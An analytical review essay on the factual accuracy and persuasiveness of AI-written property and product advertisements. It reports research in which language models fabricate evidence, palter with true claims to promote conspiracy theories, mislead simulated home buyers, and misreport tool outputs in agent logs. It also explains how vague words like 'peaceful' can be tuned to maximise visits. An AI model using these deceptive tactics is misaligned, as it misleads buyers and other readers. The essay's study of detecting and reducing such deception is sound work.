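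The AI Realtor text also says the building's age and upkeep make the condo "a sound investment", and describes "a safe, walkable community". Neither phrase affects the hard score. The building dates from 1900, which might equally suggest large repair bills, and nothing in the listing data measures crime. A method that starts from the text would at least have to decide how to treat these phrases. "Safe" is an unsupported claim under the strict rule that advertising needs.

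AI Realtor's description of the Chicago condo contains more than 20 checkable claims, including new appliances, city views and closeness to Millennium Park. The hard score covers four of them. Some of the others may be in the home insights, but neither score checks the construction year or the monthly fee. Yang nevertheless describes the hallucination checks as extensive and says they confirm accuracy "comparable to or exceeding that of human experts". That conclusion is too broad to draw from six attributes when the dataset has 95 columns.

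Averages can also hide serious errors. An advertisement with 20 claims, one of them a bedroom that doesn't exist, would score 0.95 under *FActScore*. That score is fine for comparing two systems, but it's a bad basis for deciding whether to publish. A publisher would do better to reject any draft with a false price, size or room count, whatever its score.

A text can get a perfect score even when the record is wrong. *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* suggests having people compare the finished descriptions with the product photographs. The equivalent for housing would be to visit a sample of the homes. Visits are expensive, but a small sample would be enough to estimate how often the records are wrong.

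### Professional copy as an answer key

Human realtors were typical in straying from the record. In *Can Pretrained Language Models Generate Persuasive, Faithful, and Informative Ad Text*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2022) trained models on descriptions of 200,000 products of 20 types from an online shop. The models received up to ten attributes of each product, such as title, brand and size, and some versions also received a photograph. Annotators rated each description's faithfulness on a sliding scale, reported here from 0 to 1.

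The sellers' own descriptions scored only 0.52 to 0.60, because they contained information missing from the attributes. The best models scored about the same on familiar types of product. Koto and colleagues note that the sellers' additions were probably true, since sellers know their products, and concede that their measure doesn't always capture factual accuracy.

A model trained on such text also adds details, but it has no product knowledge to base them on. Given the attributes of a T-shirt, one model generated the claim that the shirt "will never fade, peel or crack". For a digital clock, its text included delivery in 10 to 15 days and a 30-day return period. Sellers often write such things, but nothing in the attributes supported them.

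Koto and colleagues tested a model that wrote product descriptions from photographs alone. The test products were saris, computers and mobile phones, none of which had been in its training data. Annotators found persuasive words in 74% of its bullet-point descriptions, compared with 51% of the sellers', but its faithfulness score was just 0.13. It had learned the style of advertising without learning to describe these products accurately. The models in the study were small by today's standards, and the two annotators' faithfulness ratings correlated only moderately (0.51 for bullet points and 0.41 for paragraphs), but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap between persuasiveness and faithfulness.

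*Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal Data* (2024) found the same problem in advertisements for homes in Melbourne, each with about 23 recorded facts and three photographs. The human-written texts contained a significant amount of information that was in neither the facts nor the photographs.

Early developers of advertising systems mostly tried to prevent hallucinations before or during training. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) cites a system in which about 5 to 10% of generated texts contained hallucinations. One team removed training examples that mentioned things missing from the advertiser's page. Another replaced names with placeholders and filled in the real names after the model had written the text. This keeps the model from garbling names, but the sentences around them can still be false.

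In *FaithCAMERA*, Kato, Mita and colleagues (2024) at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, instead corrected the reference advertisements used for evaluation. Of 872 Japanese search advertisements by professional writers, 673 (77.1%) contained something that the advertiser's landing page and the other input didn't support. In their illustration, the page says that a pair of glasses blocks 20% more ultraviolet light than before, and the advertisement says 30%. Another advertisement offers protection from the sun's harmful rays, which is true of such glasses but isn't on the page. Kato and colleagues count both as unfaithful.

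For each advertisement, an employee experienced in producing advertisements marked the sentences on the page that supported it, deleted whatever lacked support, and wrote a new version. Three colleagues then checked the result and were unanimous in 671 of the 673 cases, which suggests that people can agree on faithfulness when they have a short text and a marked-up source. The new advertisements weren't just copied from the page, since 38.4% of their two-word sequences don't appear there. For example, the writers turned "12 hours" into "half a day".

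Kato and colleagues used the repaired set to test two training methods. Data filtering removes training examples that contain unsupported names, numbers or terms. Loss truncation ignores the examples the model predicts least accurately, on the theory that many of them are unfaithful.

| Method | Faithful texts out of 100 | Names, numbers and terms found in the source | Overlap with the repaired advertisements |
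|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 68.6% | 29.1 |
| Data filtering | 59 | 79.0% | 27.6 |
| Loss truncation | 62 | 71.0% | 28.1 |

Kato and colleagues conclude that data filtering made whole sentences less faithful, but they base this on the last column, which measures shared wording. Their human judges found 59 faithful texts with filtering and 46 without. The judges' count is more direct evidence, so filtering probably made the texts more faithful. It probably also made them somewhat less appealing, perhaps because it discarded about half of the training data. Roughly four in ten texts were still unfaithful with filtering.

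Text made by extracting sentences from the page was much more faithful than text from any of the trained models, but it had far less in common with what the professionals wrote.

### Checking while writing

Later systems check each text before the reader sees it. Simply deleting the claims that fail can ruin the text, because an unsupported claim is often what makes it persuasive.

Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, describe a chatbot called PersuaBot that replaces failed claims. In their main example, it is asking for donations to the charity Save the Children:

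1. A language model drafts a reply, which includes the story of Maria, a girl who returned to school with the charity's help. The model has made her up.
2. The system divides the draft into sections and labels each with its purpose. The purpose of Maria's section is to tell a story about the charity's impact.
3. It splits each section into claims and checks them against text from the charity's website. The Maria story fails.
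4. It searches the website for something else that would serve the same purpose, and finds Maha and Maya, two sisters whom the charity helped after a landmine injured them in Yemen.
5. It rewrites the whole reply around the facts it found. If the search finds nothing suitable, it drops that part of the appeal.

The label matters because a search for an inspiring story about a child finds a real one, while a search for "Maria" would probably have found nothing.

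Furumai and colleagues tested four chatbots with 160 crowdworkers, 40 per chatbot. The workers role-played a conversation about donating and then rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Claims supported | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| Chatbot designed for factual accuracy | 88.8% | 3.1 |
| Chatbot with hand-written donation strategies | 79.9% | 3.3 |
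| Plain GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 3.5 |

The improvement in accuracy over GPT-3.5 is large. The improvement in persuasiveness is less certain, because ratings varied a lot and each group was small. The 0.4-point lead is about 1.8 standard errors, based on the published figures, so it could be due to chance. The result does suggest that the corrections didn't make the chatbot much less persuasive, which is the more useful finding for anyone who wants to add a checker. However, the workers only gave ratings and didn't have to give any money.

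Furumai and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. They say PersuaBot had the highest share of supported claims in every experiment, but their results include two exceptions when the underlying model was Llama 3. In one, with users who resisted donating, 94.8% of PersuaBot's claims were supported, compared with 96.7% for the accuracy-focused chatbot.

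In other tests with Llama 3, the accuracy-focused chatbot did worse than Llama 3 without checking. When it tried to persuade reluctant users to visit Japan, 66.8% of its claims had support, compared with 80.5% for the plain model. Furumai and colleagues think the chatbot had too few facts left after checking, so it invented new ones. If they're right, deleting claims and then asking a model to carry on persuading can increase the share of claims that lack support.

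PersuaBot doesn't check opinions or any section it classifies as having no factual claims, so "sound investment" might pass. Step 5 also rewrites the reply after the checking is over, so an error introduced then would reach the user.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Persuasion*, used a similar loop for a film recommender. The system picks one of six persuasive strategies, such as citing awards or describing the plot, and writes an explanation of why the user should watch the film. A critic then compares the explanation with the film's recorded details, and a second prompt revises it up to twice. The critic doesn't see the conversation, a sensible choice given the researchers' findings about what causes false claims.

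An older recommender's less credible explanations had more in common with what the user had said, and less in common with the facts about the film, than its more credible ones. A user who asks for something funny may hear about the humour in a thriller. AI Realtor's claim of "top-tier safety" in Bronzeville probably has the same cause. A critic that isn't given the user's preferences is less likely to accept a claim because it matches them.

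On average over two datasets, the system beat the best alternative by 8.17% on credibility and 5.07% on persuasiveness. Language models played the users and gave the scores, which correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.6). The persuasiveness formula can also reward overselling. It compares the evaluator's wish to see the film before the explanation, after it, and after reading the full facts. If those ratings are 2, 4 and 4, the explanation scores 1 because it raised interest as much as the full facts did. If the middle rating is 5, the explanation has oversold the film but scores higher, at 1.5.

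Qin and colleagues also took moderately credible explanations and revised them repeatedly. Credibility kept rising, but persuasiveness sometimes fell. The researchers read the results and found that the system often just deleted the false parts. PersuaBot's approach of searching for a true replacement is better when the record contains one.

More recent systems combine these ideas. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop's system that writes copy from live product data and checks it with both fixed rules and a language model. INTERACTOR, which writes objections to unsupported details, is a newer version of the critic. For a housing advertisement, fixed rules should handle the numbers, since a program can compare $289 with $389 without error, but a model is needed to check claims like "steps from the lake".

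### How reliable are automatic checkers?

All of these designs depend on a model that can recognise an unsupported claim. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims in many languages. GPT-4o, which also did the checking for AI Realtor, was the most accurate at 73.3%, but it gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. Comparing a price with a listing is much easier than judging those claims, but a system that uses such a checker still needs a rule for missing verdicts. In advertising, the safe rule is to treat a missing verdict as a failed check.

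Some apparent mistakes by checkers are caused by errors in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous cases in the standard benchmarks. It also found that the largest general-purpose models, given a few worked examples, were among the best checkers. But they are expensive to run on every claim, so there is still demand for small specialised checkers.

The most recent large test is by Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They took real texts in English and Chinese, had language models insert errors such as a wrong date or an invented detail, and asked 14 models to tell the altered texts from the originals. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at about 84%. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, which isn't much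 better than guessing. Nearly all the models were considerably worse at locating and correcting an error than at noticing that a text contained one. Systems like PersuaBot have to find a bad claim before they can replace it, so this weakness matters for them.

In a second test, the models read logs of AI agents and looked for places where an agent had departed from its instructions or misreported what a tool had returned. This is closer to checking an advertisement, because the model is given the evidence and doesn't have to recall it. But the best scores were lower, at 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining information across a long context. A good checker would probably do better on listings, because a property record is much shorter than most agent logs and newer models have come out since.

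Even an imperfect checker can be useful if the system removes every claim the checker flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false and that the checker correctly judges 84% of the true claims and 84% of the false ones. It would catch 42 false claims and wrongly flag 152 true ones. The remaining text would contain 8 false claims out of 806, so the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%. Losing the 152 true claims usually matters little, because a listing tends to have more good features than fit in a paragraph. But if the checker flags a fact the buyer needs, such as the monthly fee, the system should correct it and keep it.

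## How true statements can mislead

A perfect checker would still approve the condo's "No rent, no landlord" advertisement, which leaves out the monthly fee. Economic theory offers one reason not to worry about such omissions, which is that sellers gain nothing from them if buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing.

### When silence gives the seller away

Economists call this argument unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each develop a version of it. The argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify what they say.

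Suppose four condos are identical except for their monthly fees, which are $100, $200, $300 and $400. Buyers know that these are the four possible fees and that each is equally common, but they don't know which condo has which. If no seller mentions the fee, buyers expect the average, $250. That is unfair to the sellers with fees of $100 and $200, so those two publish theirs. The process then continues:

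| Sellers still silent | Fee that buyers expect from a silent seller | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $250 | The $100 and $200 sellers |
| $300 and $400 | $350 | The $300 seller |
| $400 | $400 | Nobody |

By the end, buyers can infer the fee from a seller's silence as clearly as if the seller had published it. The same happens with any number of quality levels, because the best silent seller is always better than the average silent seller. In Milgrom's model, buyers therefore expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. A buyer who reasoned like this would read "No rent, no landlord" and suspect a large fee.

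Real buyers often can't treat every missing detail as bad news, because a paragraph has no room for most of the 95 columns in AI Realtor's listing data. A buyer who did so would rule out every home. A seller can therefore hide a bad attribute among the dozens left out for lack of space.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be fairly, but not completely, sceptical. In the example, the $300 seller will publish as long as silence makes buyers expect more than $300. But if buyers still expect $250, both the $300 and the $400 sellers will keep quiet, and whoever buys the $400 condo will pay $150 a month more than they expected.

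Laboratory evidence suggests that people are too trusting when others withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player, the sender, could disclose private information to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

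Home buyers get little such feedback, though experienced ones may know what to ask. Receivers in the game also saw nothing in place of the missing information, whereas readers of the condo advertisement get a cheerful sentence about rent where the fee should be. That sentence probably makes the omission harder to notice.

### "Peaceful" for 60 homes out of 100

Unravelling applies to facts a buyer can verify, such as a fee, but not to a description like "peaceful", which has no agreed test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a persuader can gain by controlling information, even when the audience is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader is doing. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case so that a judge will convict as often as possible. The numbers in that example also work for homes.

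Suppose that 30 of every 100 homes on a property website are quiet, and that buyers visit a home only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be quiet. With no other information, buyers think each home is 30% likely to be quiet, so they visit none. If the website called all the quiet homes and no others "peaceful", buyers would visit those 30.

The website can do better by using "peaceful" for all 30 quiet homes and for 3/7 of the 70 noisy ones, which adds another 30. The chance that a "peaceful" home is quiet is then:

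P(quiet | "peaceful") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just high enough, so buyers visit 60 homes. They correctly conclude that the remaining 40 are noisy.

The buyers haven't made a mistake, since they know that "peaceful" is right only half the time. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires only that their beliefs average out to the 30% they started with, which they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). More generally, if a share p of homes is quiet and buyers need a probability of at least t (with t above p), the website can use the word to send them to at most p/t of the homes. If buyers insisted on 75%, the limit would be 0.3/0.75, or 40 of the 100 homes, and the website could include only 10 noisy ones.

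Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the judge, when convicting, is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Buyers, similarly, are no better off with the advertisements than without them. A buyer who ignored them and stayed at home would be right about the 70 noisy homes. One who followed them would also be right about 70 homes: the 40 without the label that they skipped and the 30 quiet ones that they visited. The website, however, gets twice as many visits as it would by being fully informative.

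The model makes the strong assumption that the persuader chooses a rule in advance, the audience knows the rule, and the persuader reports the result honestly. The law requires this of the prosecutor but not of home sellers, and anyone selling a noisy home has a reason to call it "peaceful". If all 70 sellers with noisy homes did so, every seller would be using the word, and buyers would ignore it.

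A language model that writes for a whole website fits the theory better than individual sellers do, because one rule decides which homes are described with the word. The operator of a system like AI Realtor can change the cut-off score for mentioning a feature. An operator who only counted visits could keep lowering the cut-off until the word stopped attracting visitors, and would end up near the prosecutor's solution without knowing any economics.

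None of this requires the website to misstate an attribute. A writer can call a home "peaceful" because it is on a side street, has double glazing or overlooks a park, even if a railway line runs behind it. Each fact gives the word some support, and the writer can choose how much is enough because nobody has defined it. Faithfulness scores that compare prices and room counts with the record would be the same for the 30 quiet homes and the 30 noisy ones.

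A measurement would remove most of this freedom. If every record included the noise level in the bedroom, the owners of quiet homes would publish theirs, and buyers would again start to suspect listings that left it out. Where no measurement exists, a website could publish a definition, for example that "peaceful" means no bedroom faces a main road or a railway. That would turn the feature into an attribute that buyers can check.

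### Paltering

The "no rent" advertisement goes further than a vague word does. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It distinguishes this from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to correct a false belief. "No rent, no landlord" is a palter. "The monthly fee is $289" would be a lie by commission, and saying nothing when a buyer assumes there is no fee would be a lie by omission.

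In one experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play the owner of a piece of land worth up to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated face to face with a trained assistant playing a buyer who secretly planned to develop the land commercially. When the student asked about this plan, the buyer admitted it, lied about it, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

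| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial development | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering (misleading someone with true statements) did almost as much damage as lying, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. When the sellers later learned of the buyer's plan, they rated the truthful buyer's honesty at 6.0 out of 7, the palterer's at 3.0 and the liar's at 2.3. Each group had fewer than 30 people, but the gap between truth and paltering is too large to be explained by the small groups.

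People also seem more comfortable paltering (misleading with true statements) than lying. In an online experiment with 550 participants, Rogers and colleagues asked each person to sell a used car that had twice failed to start. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter about how well the car had started in freezing weather. The lie offered an 80% chance of a sale and the palter 60%, yet 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. A rule against false statements may therefore lead sellers to palter rather than be candid.

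In this paper's survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% who admitted to outright lies. This finding calls for caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has since been accused of falsifying data in other research, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a public record of who collected the data, three of the other authors report that Gino helped to collect the survey data but not the data for any of the experiments. The fourth didn't know.

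### A chatbot told to use only true claims

If people palter when lying isn't an option, a language model might do the same. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The experiments included only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Participants then chatted, typically for five to ten minutes, with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

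In the second experiment, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against, and the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. The first experiment, which used a version without safeguards, gave similar results. The standard model's safeguards hardly interfered, since it promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

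In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to argue only with accurate claims. Another language model with web access rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims scoring below 40 counted as false.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Change in belief | Average accuracy of its claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
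| Argue for, may invent evidence | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Argue for, accurate claims only | +4.55 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Argue against, may invent evidence | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Argue against, accurate claims only | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

The truth constraint, a few sentences added to the prompt, made the model less than half as effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The model became only slightly less effective at arguing against them, and that difference could be due to chance.

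The comparison isn't quite clean, though, because Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment and didn't preregister the third. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, although age had no reliable link with susceptibility in the pooled data from all four experiments. (People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less.) The new prompt also both demanded accuracy and stopped inviting the model to make things up, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

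Part of the drop came from GPT-4o failing to follow its instructions. Under the truth constraint, it argued for the theory in only 85.2% of conversations. In many of the others, it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

In their discussion, Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to this non-compliance, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments contributed about as much. When the constrained model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or between 7 and 8 points. So of the roughly 7 points lost under the constraint, about 4 were due to weaker arguments and about 3 to conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory.

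The distinction matters for advertising because a model selling a condo has little reason to change sides halfway through, so only the loss from weaker arguments would be likely to carry over. Costello and colleagues also compared arguments for and against the theories using only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction. The advantage of arguing against was then just 3.1 points, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 6.1.

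Costello and colleagues think that GPT-4o raised belief with accurate claims by paltering: it emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. As evidence, they looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment whose claims were most accurate, where belief still rose by 5.1 points with the constraint and by 11.5 points without it.

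The second of those figures is almost the same as the standard model's overall average of 11.9, so the conversations with the fewest falsehoods were about as persuasive as the rest. This may partly reflect the choice of theory, since a theory with more true facts in its favour is easier to defend honestly. Still, the result suggests that false claims weren't the main source of the persuasion. It also suggests that the truth constraint did more than remove false claims, because the constrained model was much less persuasive even when both models were mostly accurate. The constrained model may have hedged more or supplied more context, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

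### Four newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, used four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards. All of them had permission to invent evidence. Here is what happened when their instructions were to argue for the theory:

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
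| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points when arguing against the theories. Most of these effects are much larger than GPT-4o's, possibly because the newer models wrote about twice as much. Among the three models that promoted the theories, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model clearly doesn't need to make more false claims to be more persuasive.

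GPT-5.2 behaved as though it already had a truth constraint. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. All four models tested have since been superseded, and a developer can change this behaviour between versions, but the result shows that a highly capable model can behave this way by default. A housing advertisement probably wouldn't trigger the same reaction, because conspiracy theories are a well-known kind of falsehood, while "No rent, no landlord" looks like ordinary sales copy.

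Participants couldn't be relied on to notice the problem. In the second experiment, people who talked to the model promoting a theory rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer than did people who talked to the model arguing against one. They also found it less adversarial and no more biased. Asking readers how trustworthy an advertisement seems may therefore not reveal whether it is misleading.

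Corrections worked well. After the second experiment, participants whose belief the model had tried to raise learned that it might have used false information. They then had another conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points lower than before the experiment. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of fabricated evidence, then dropped to 10% after the correction.

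Those conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and the correcting model had the whole transcript and the first model's secret instructions. Few buyers will get a correction like that. Palters should also be harder to correct than lies, because there is no false sentence to rebut. Costello and colleagues similarly argue that fact-checkers can't flag a claim that is technically accurate.

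In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After conversations that argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. In conversations that promoted the theory, Claude and Grok increased the share willing to post in its favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change, and GPT-5.2 reduced the share by 20.8 points.

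Changes in belief don't explain this difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. If so, the finding is little reassurance for home buyers, because visiting a condo is a private decision and a disappointing visit doesn't harm their reputation.

### True claims and a true conclusion

Costello and colleagues distinguish between local truth, whether each claim in an argument is true, and global truth, whether its conclusion is true. Their fact-checking model classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o was therefore defending mostly false conclusions with claims that averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy.

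Checking each claim separately measures only local truth, which is why the "no rent" advertisement passes.

To extend the check to conclusions, a model could list what an ordinary reader would infer from the text and compare each inference with the record, much as advertisements are legally judged by their overall impression. For the condo, the list would probably include "I won't have a monthly housing payment", which the recorded fee contradicts.

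Measuring whether a text has misled its readers is easier for conspiracy theories than for housing advertisements. Each participant's theory was a single statement that a fact-checker could rate, but the main conclusion of a housing advertisement is that the home is worth a visit, which isn't simply true or false. The beliefs that lead a buyer to that conclusion, such as beliefs about noise or monthly costs, can be false, so it makes sense to choose the important questions in advance and measure what readers believe about each one.

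### Scoring what the reader believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, do this with a measure called belief misalignment. They describe the world as a list of statements, such as "the house has a garage", and compare the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after a conversation:

R = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

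Here φᵢ is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the listener's belief in that statement, and n is the number of times the speaker spoke. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

The measure captures the effect of the word "peaceful" in the earlier example. Reading it raises a buyer's confidence that the home is quiet from 30% to 50%. If the home is noisy, the distance from the truth grows from 0.3 to 0.5, for a score of +0.2. If it is quiet, the distance shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5, for a score of −0.2. Both advertisements use the same wording, so no method that uses only sentences and recorded attributes could distinguish them.

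Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on conversations between language models. In one task, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to come to a house showing. The task listed five features of the house: whether it was big, was in a quiet neighbourhood, and had a garage, a basement and a backyard. The other tasks involved nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over a set of items. A language model estimated the listener's beliefs after each of the speaker's turns.

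Twenty people then rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction and 0.61 for a count of false statements. With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance, but belief misalignment's lead over the count of false statements is more convincing.

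Abdulhai and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On the house task, models that were not told to deceive scored from 0.20, for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, to 0.67, for the version trained to follow instructions. Their text also gives 0.52 for the second model, but the 235% increase they report fits 0.67. They describe the average of 0.41 across all tasks as a non-trivial level of deception.

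That description may be too harsh. According to the paper, the original scores on the house task usually ran from −1 to 0.5. If that range was stretched evenly to run from 0 to 1, an original score of zero, meaning no change in accuracy, would become about 0.67. The typical seller would then have left buyers better informed, and even the worst would have done no net harm. The scores are good for ranking sellers, but a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that a model misled anyone 41% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in 26% of their turns, matches a different measure, in which a judge model marked each reply as deceptive or not.

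Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The trained model scored 0.11 on the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. They call this a 77.6% reduction in deception. The percentage means little if zero on the scale is arbitrary, but the simulated buyers ended up with beliefs much closer to the truth.

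Success at the task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, though it might matter to a seller. Fine-tuning the model on a filtered set of conversations seems to be a better trade-off, with a misalignment score of 0.25 and a success score of 0.52.

Telling a model to be honest gave mixed results. A Gemma model's score improved from 0.48 to 0.33, but a large Llama model scored 0.75 with the instruction, worse than the 0.67 a similar model scored without it. The truth constraint that worked on GPT-4o may not work on every model.

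### What belief scores miss

Belief misalignment measures the change in how far a belief is from the truth, so it misses the simplest kind of lie by omission. If a buyer already wrongly believes that a condo has no monthly fee and the seller stays silent, that distance doesn't change and the score is zero.

Abdulhai and colleagues present an example in which their measure appears to catch an omission. A charity worker says nothing false but avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. The conversation scores +0.25, which they attribute to false beliefs such as the donor's belief that the charity has helped that many. But their published readings show that the donor held this belief from the start, so it can't have raised the score. The increase came from two other beliefs that changed at the end of the conversation. One was that the charity wasn't planning a community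 kitchen, although the worker had talked about the kitchen in almost every reply. That change looks like an error by the model estimating the donor's beliefs.

The total can also fail to show that one claim is misleading if another is helpful. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that the Chicago condo has only one bedroom and 80% likely that it has a monthly fee. After reading the "no rent" version, they are certain that it has only one bedroom but only 30% confident that there is a fee. Their total distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 before reading and 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 afterwards, so the advertisement scores zero. Scoring each feature separately would show that the reader is now badly wrong about the fee.

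The experiments also treat the features as independent, whereas real buyers infer one feature from another. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer assumes that it has many bedrooms too, and visits a house that doesn't. Much paltering works through this kind of inference, but the researchers left it out because human annotators would have found it hard to judge reliably.

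All the listeners were naive language models that had no reason to suspect the speaker. A property website could instead show real people an advertisement, ask what they would expect to pay each month, and compare their answers with the $389 in the record. That costs more than running an automatic checker, but the website would only need to test the phrases it uses most, not every listing.

Even accurate measurements of belief couldn't replace checking the claims. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who falsely says that a small house with many bedrooms is big. The buyer, who cares most about the number of bedrooms, correctly concludes that the house probably has many. The lie has made that belief more accurate, so a system that scored only the beliefs that mattered most to the buyer would reward the lie.

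## Measuring persuasion by what people choose

To find out whether an advertisement made anyone want the home, researchers have to look at what people choose. Comparing readers' beliefs with the truth can only show whether the advertisement misled them. Here are the usual measures of choice, ordered by how close they come to a real decision, with the closest last.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
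|---|---|---|
| Rating ("how convincing is this, from 1 to 7?") | How the text strikes a reader | Whether the reader would act on it |
| Choice between two texts | Which description of the same home a reader likes better | Whether either would lead to a visit |
| Click | That the text won some real attention | Whether the reader liked what came next |
| Purchase or donation | That someone gave up money | Whether they were right to |
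| Later satisfaction, returns or repeat purchases | Whether the choice held up | Which part of the text was responsible |

The measures near the bottom are better evidence, but they take longer to collect and produce less data. Home sales are an extreme case because each home sells once, often months after the listing appears. That is probably why the main experiment on housing advertisements had people choose between two texts.

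### AI Realtor against the professionals

Wu and colleagues recruited about 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All lived in Illinois and knew Chicago's housing market. Each compared ten pairs of descriptions, drawn from about 1,000 Chicago listings. For each pair, the participant saw the home's photographs and basic facts, read both descriptions without knowing who or what had written them, and said which was better and by how much.

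Wu and colleagues admitted only participants who correctly answered questions about a sample listing. Some later pairs of descriptions were nearly identical, to catch people who weren't reading. Others contained an engaging human-written description and one that a model had deliberately made dull. The researchers also paid bonuses and asked participants to give written reasons for their choices.

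They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every competitor starts at 1000 and takes points from those it beats. If A is rated e_A and B is rated e_B, the predicted chance that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_B − e_A)/400))

After each contest, the winner gains 32 × (1 − P) points, where P is its chance of winning under the formula, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the two systems have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A system rated 1318 gains only about 3 points for beating one rated 947, but loses about 29 if it is beaten.

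| System | Elo rating | Implied chance of beating the human text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Realtor, full system | 1318 | 89% |
| AI Realtor, grounding module only | 1151 | 76% |
| GPT-4o given the home's attributes | 1052 | 65% |
| Professional realtors | 947 | |

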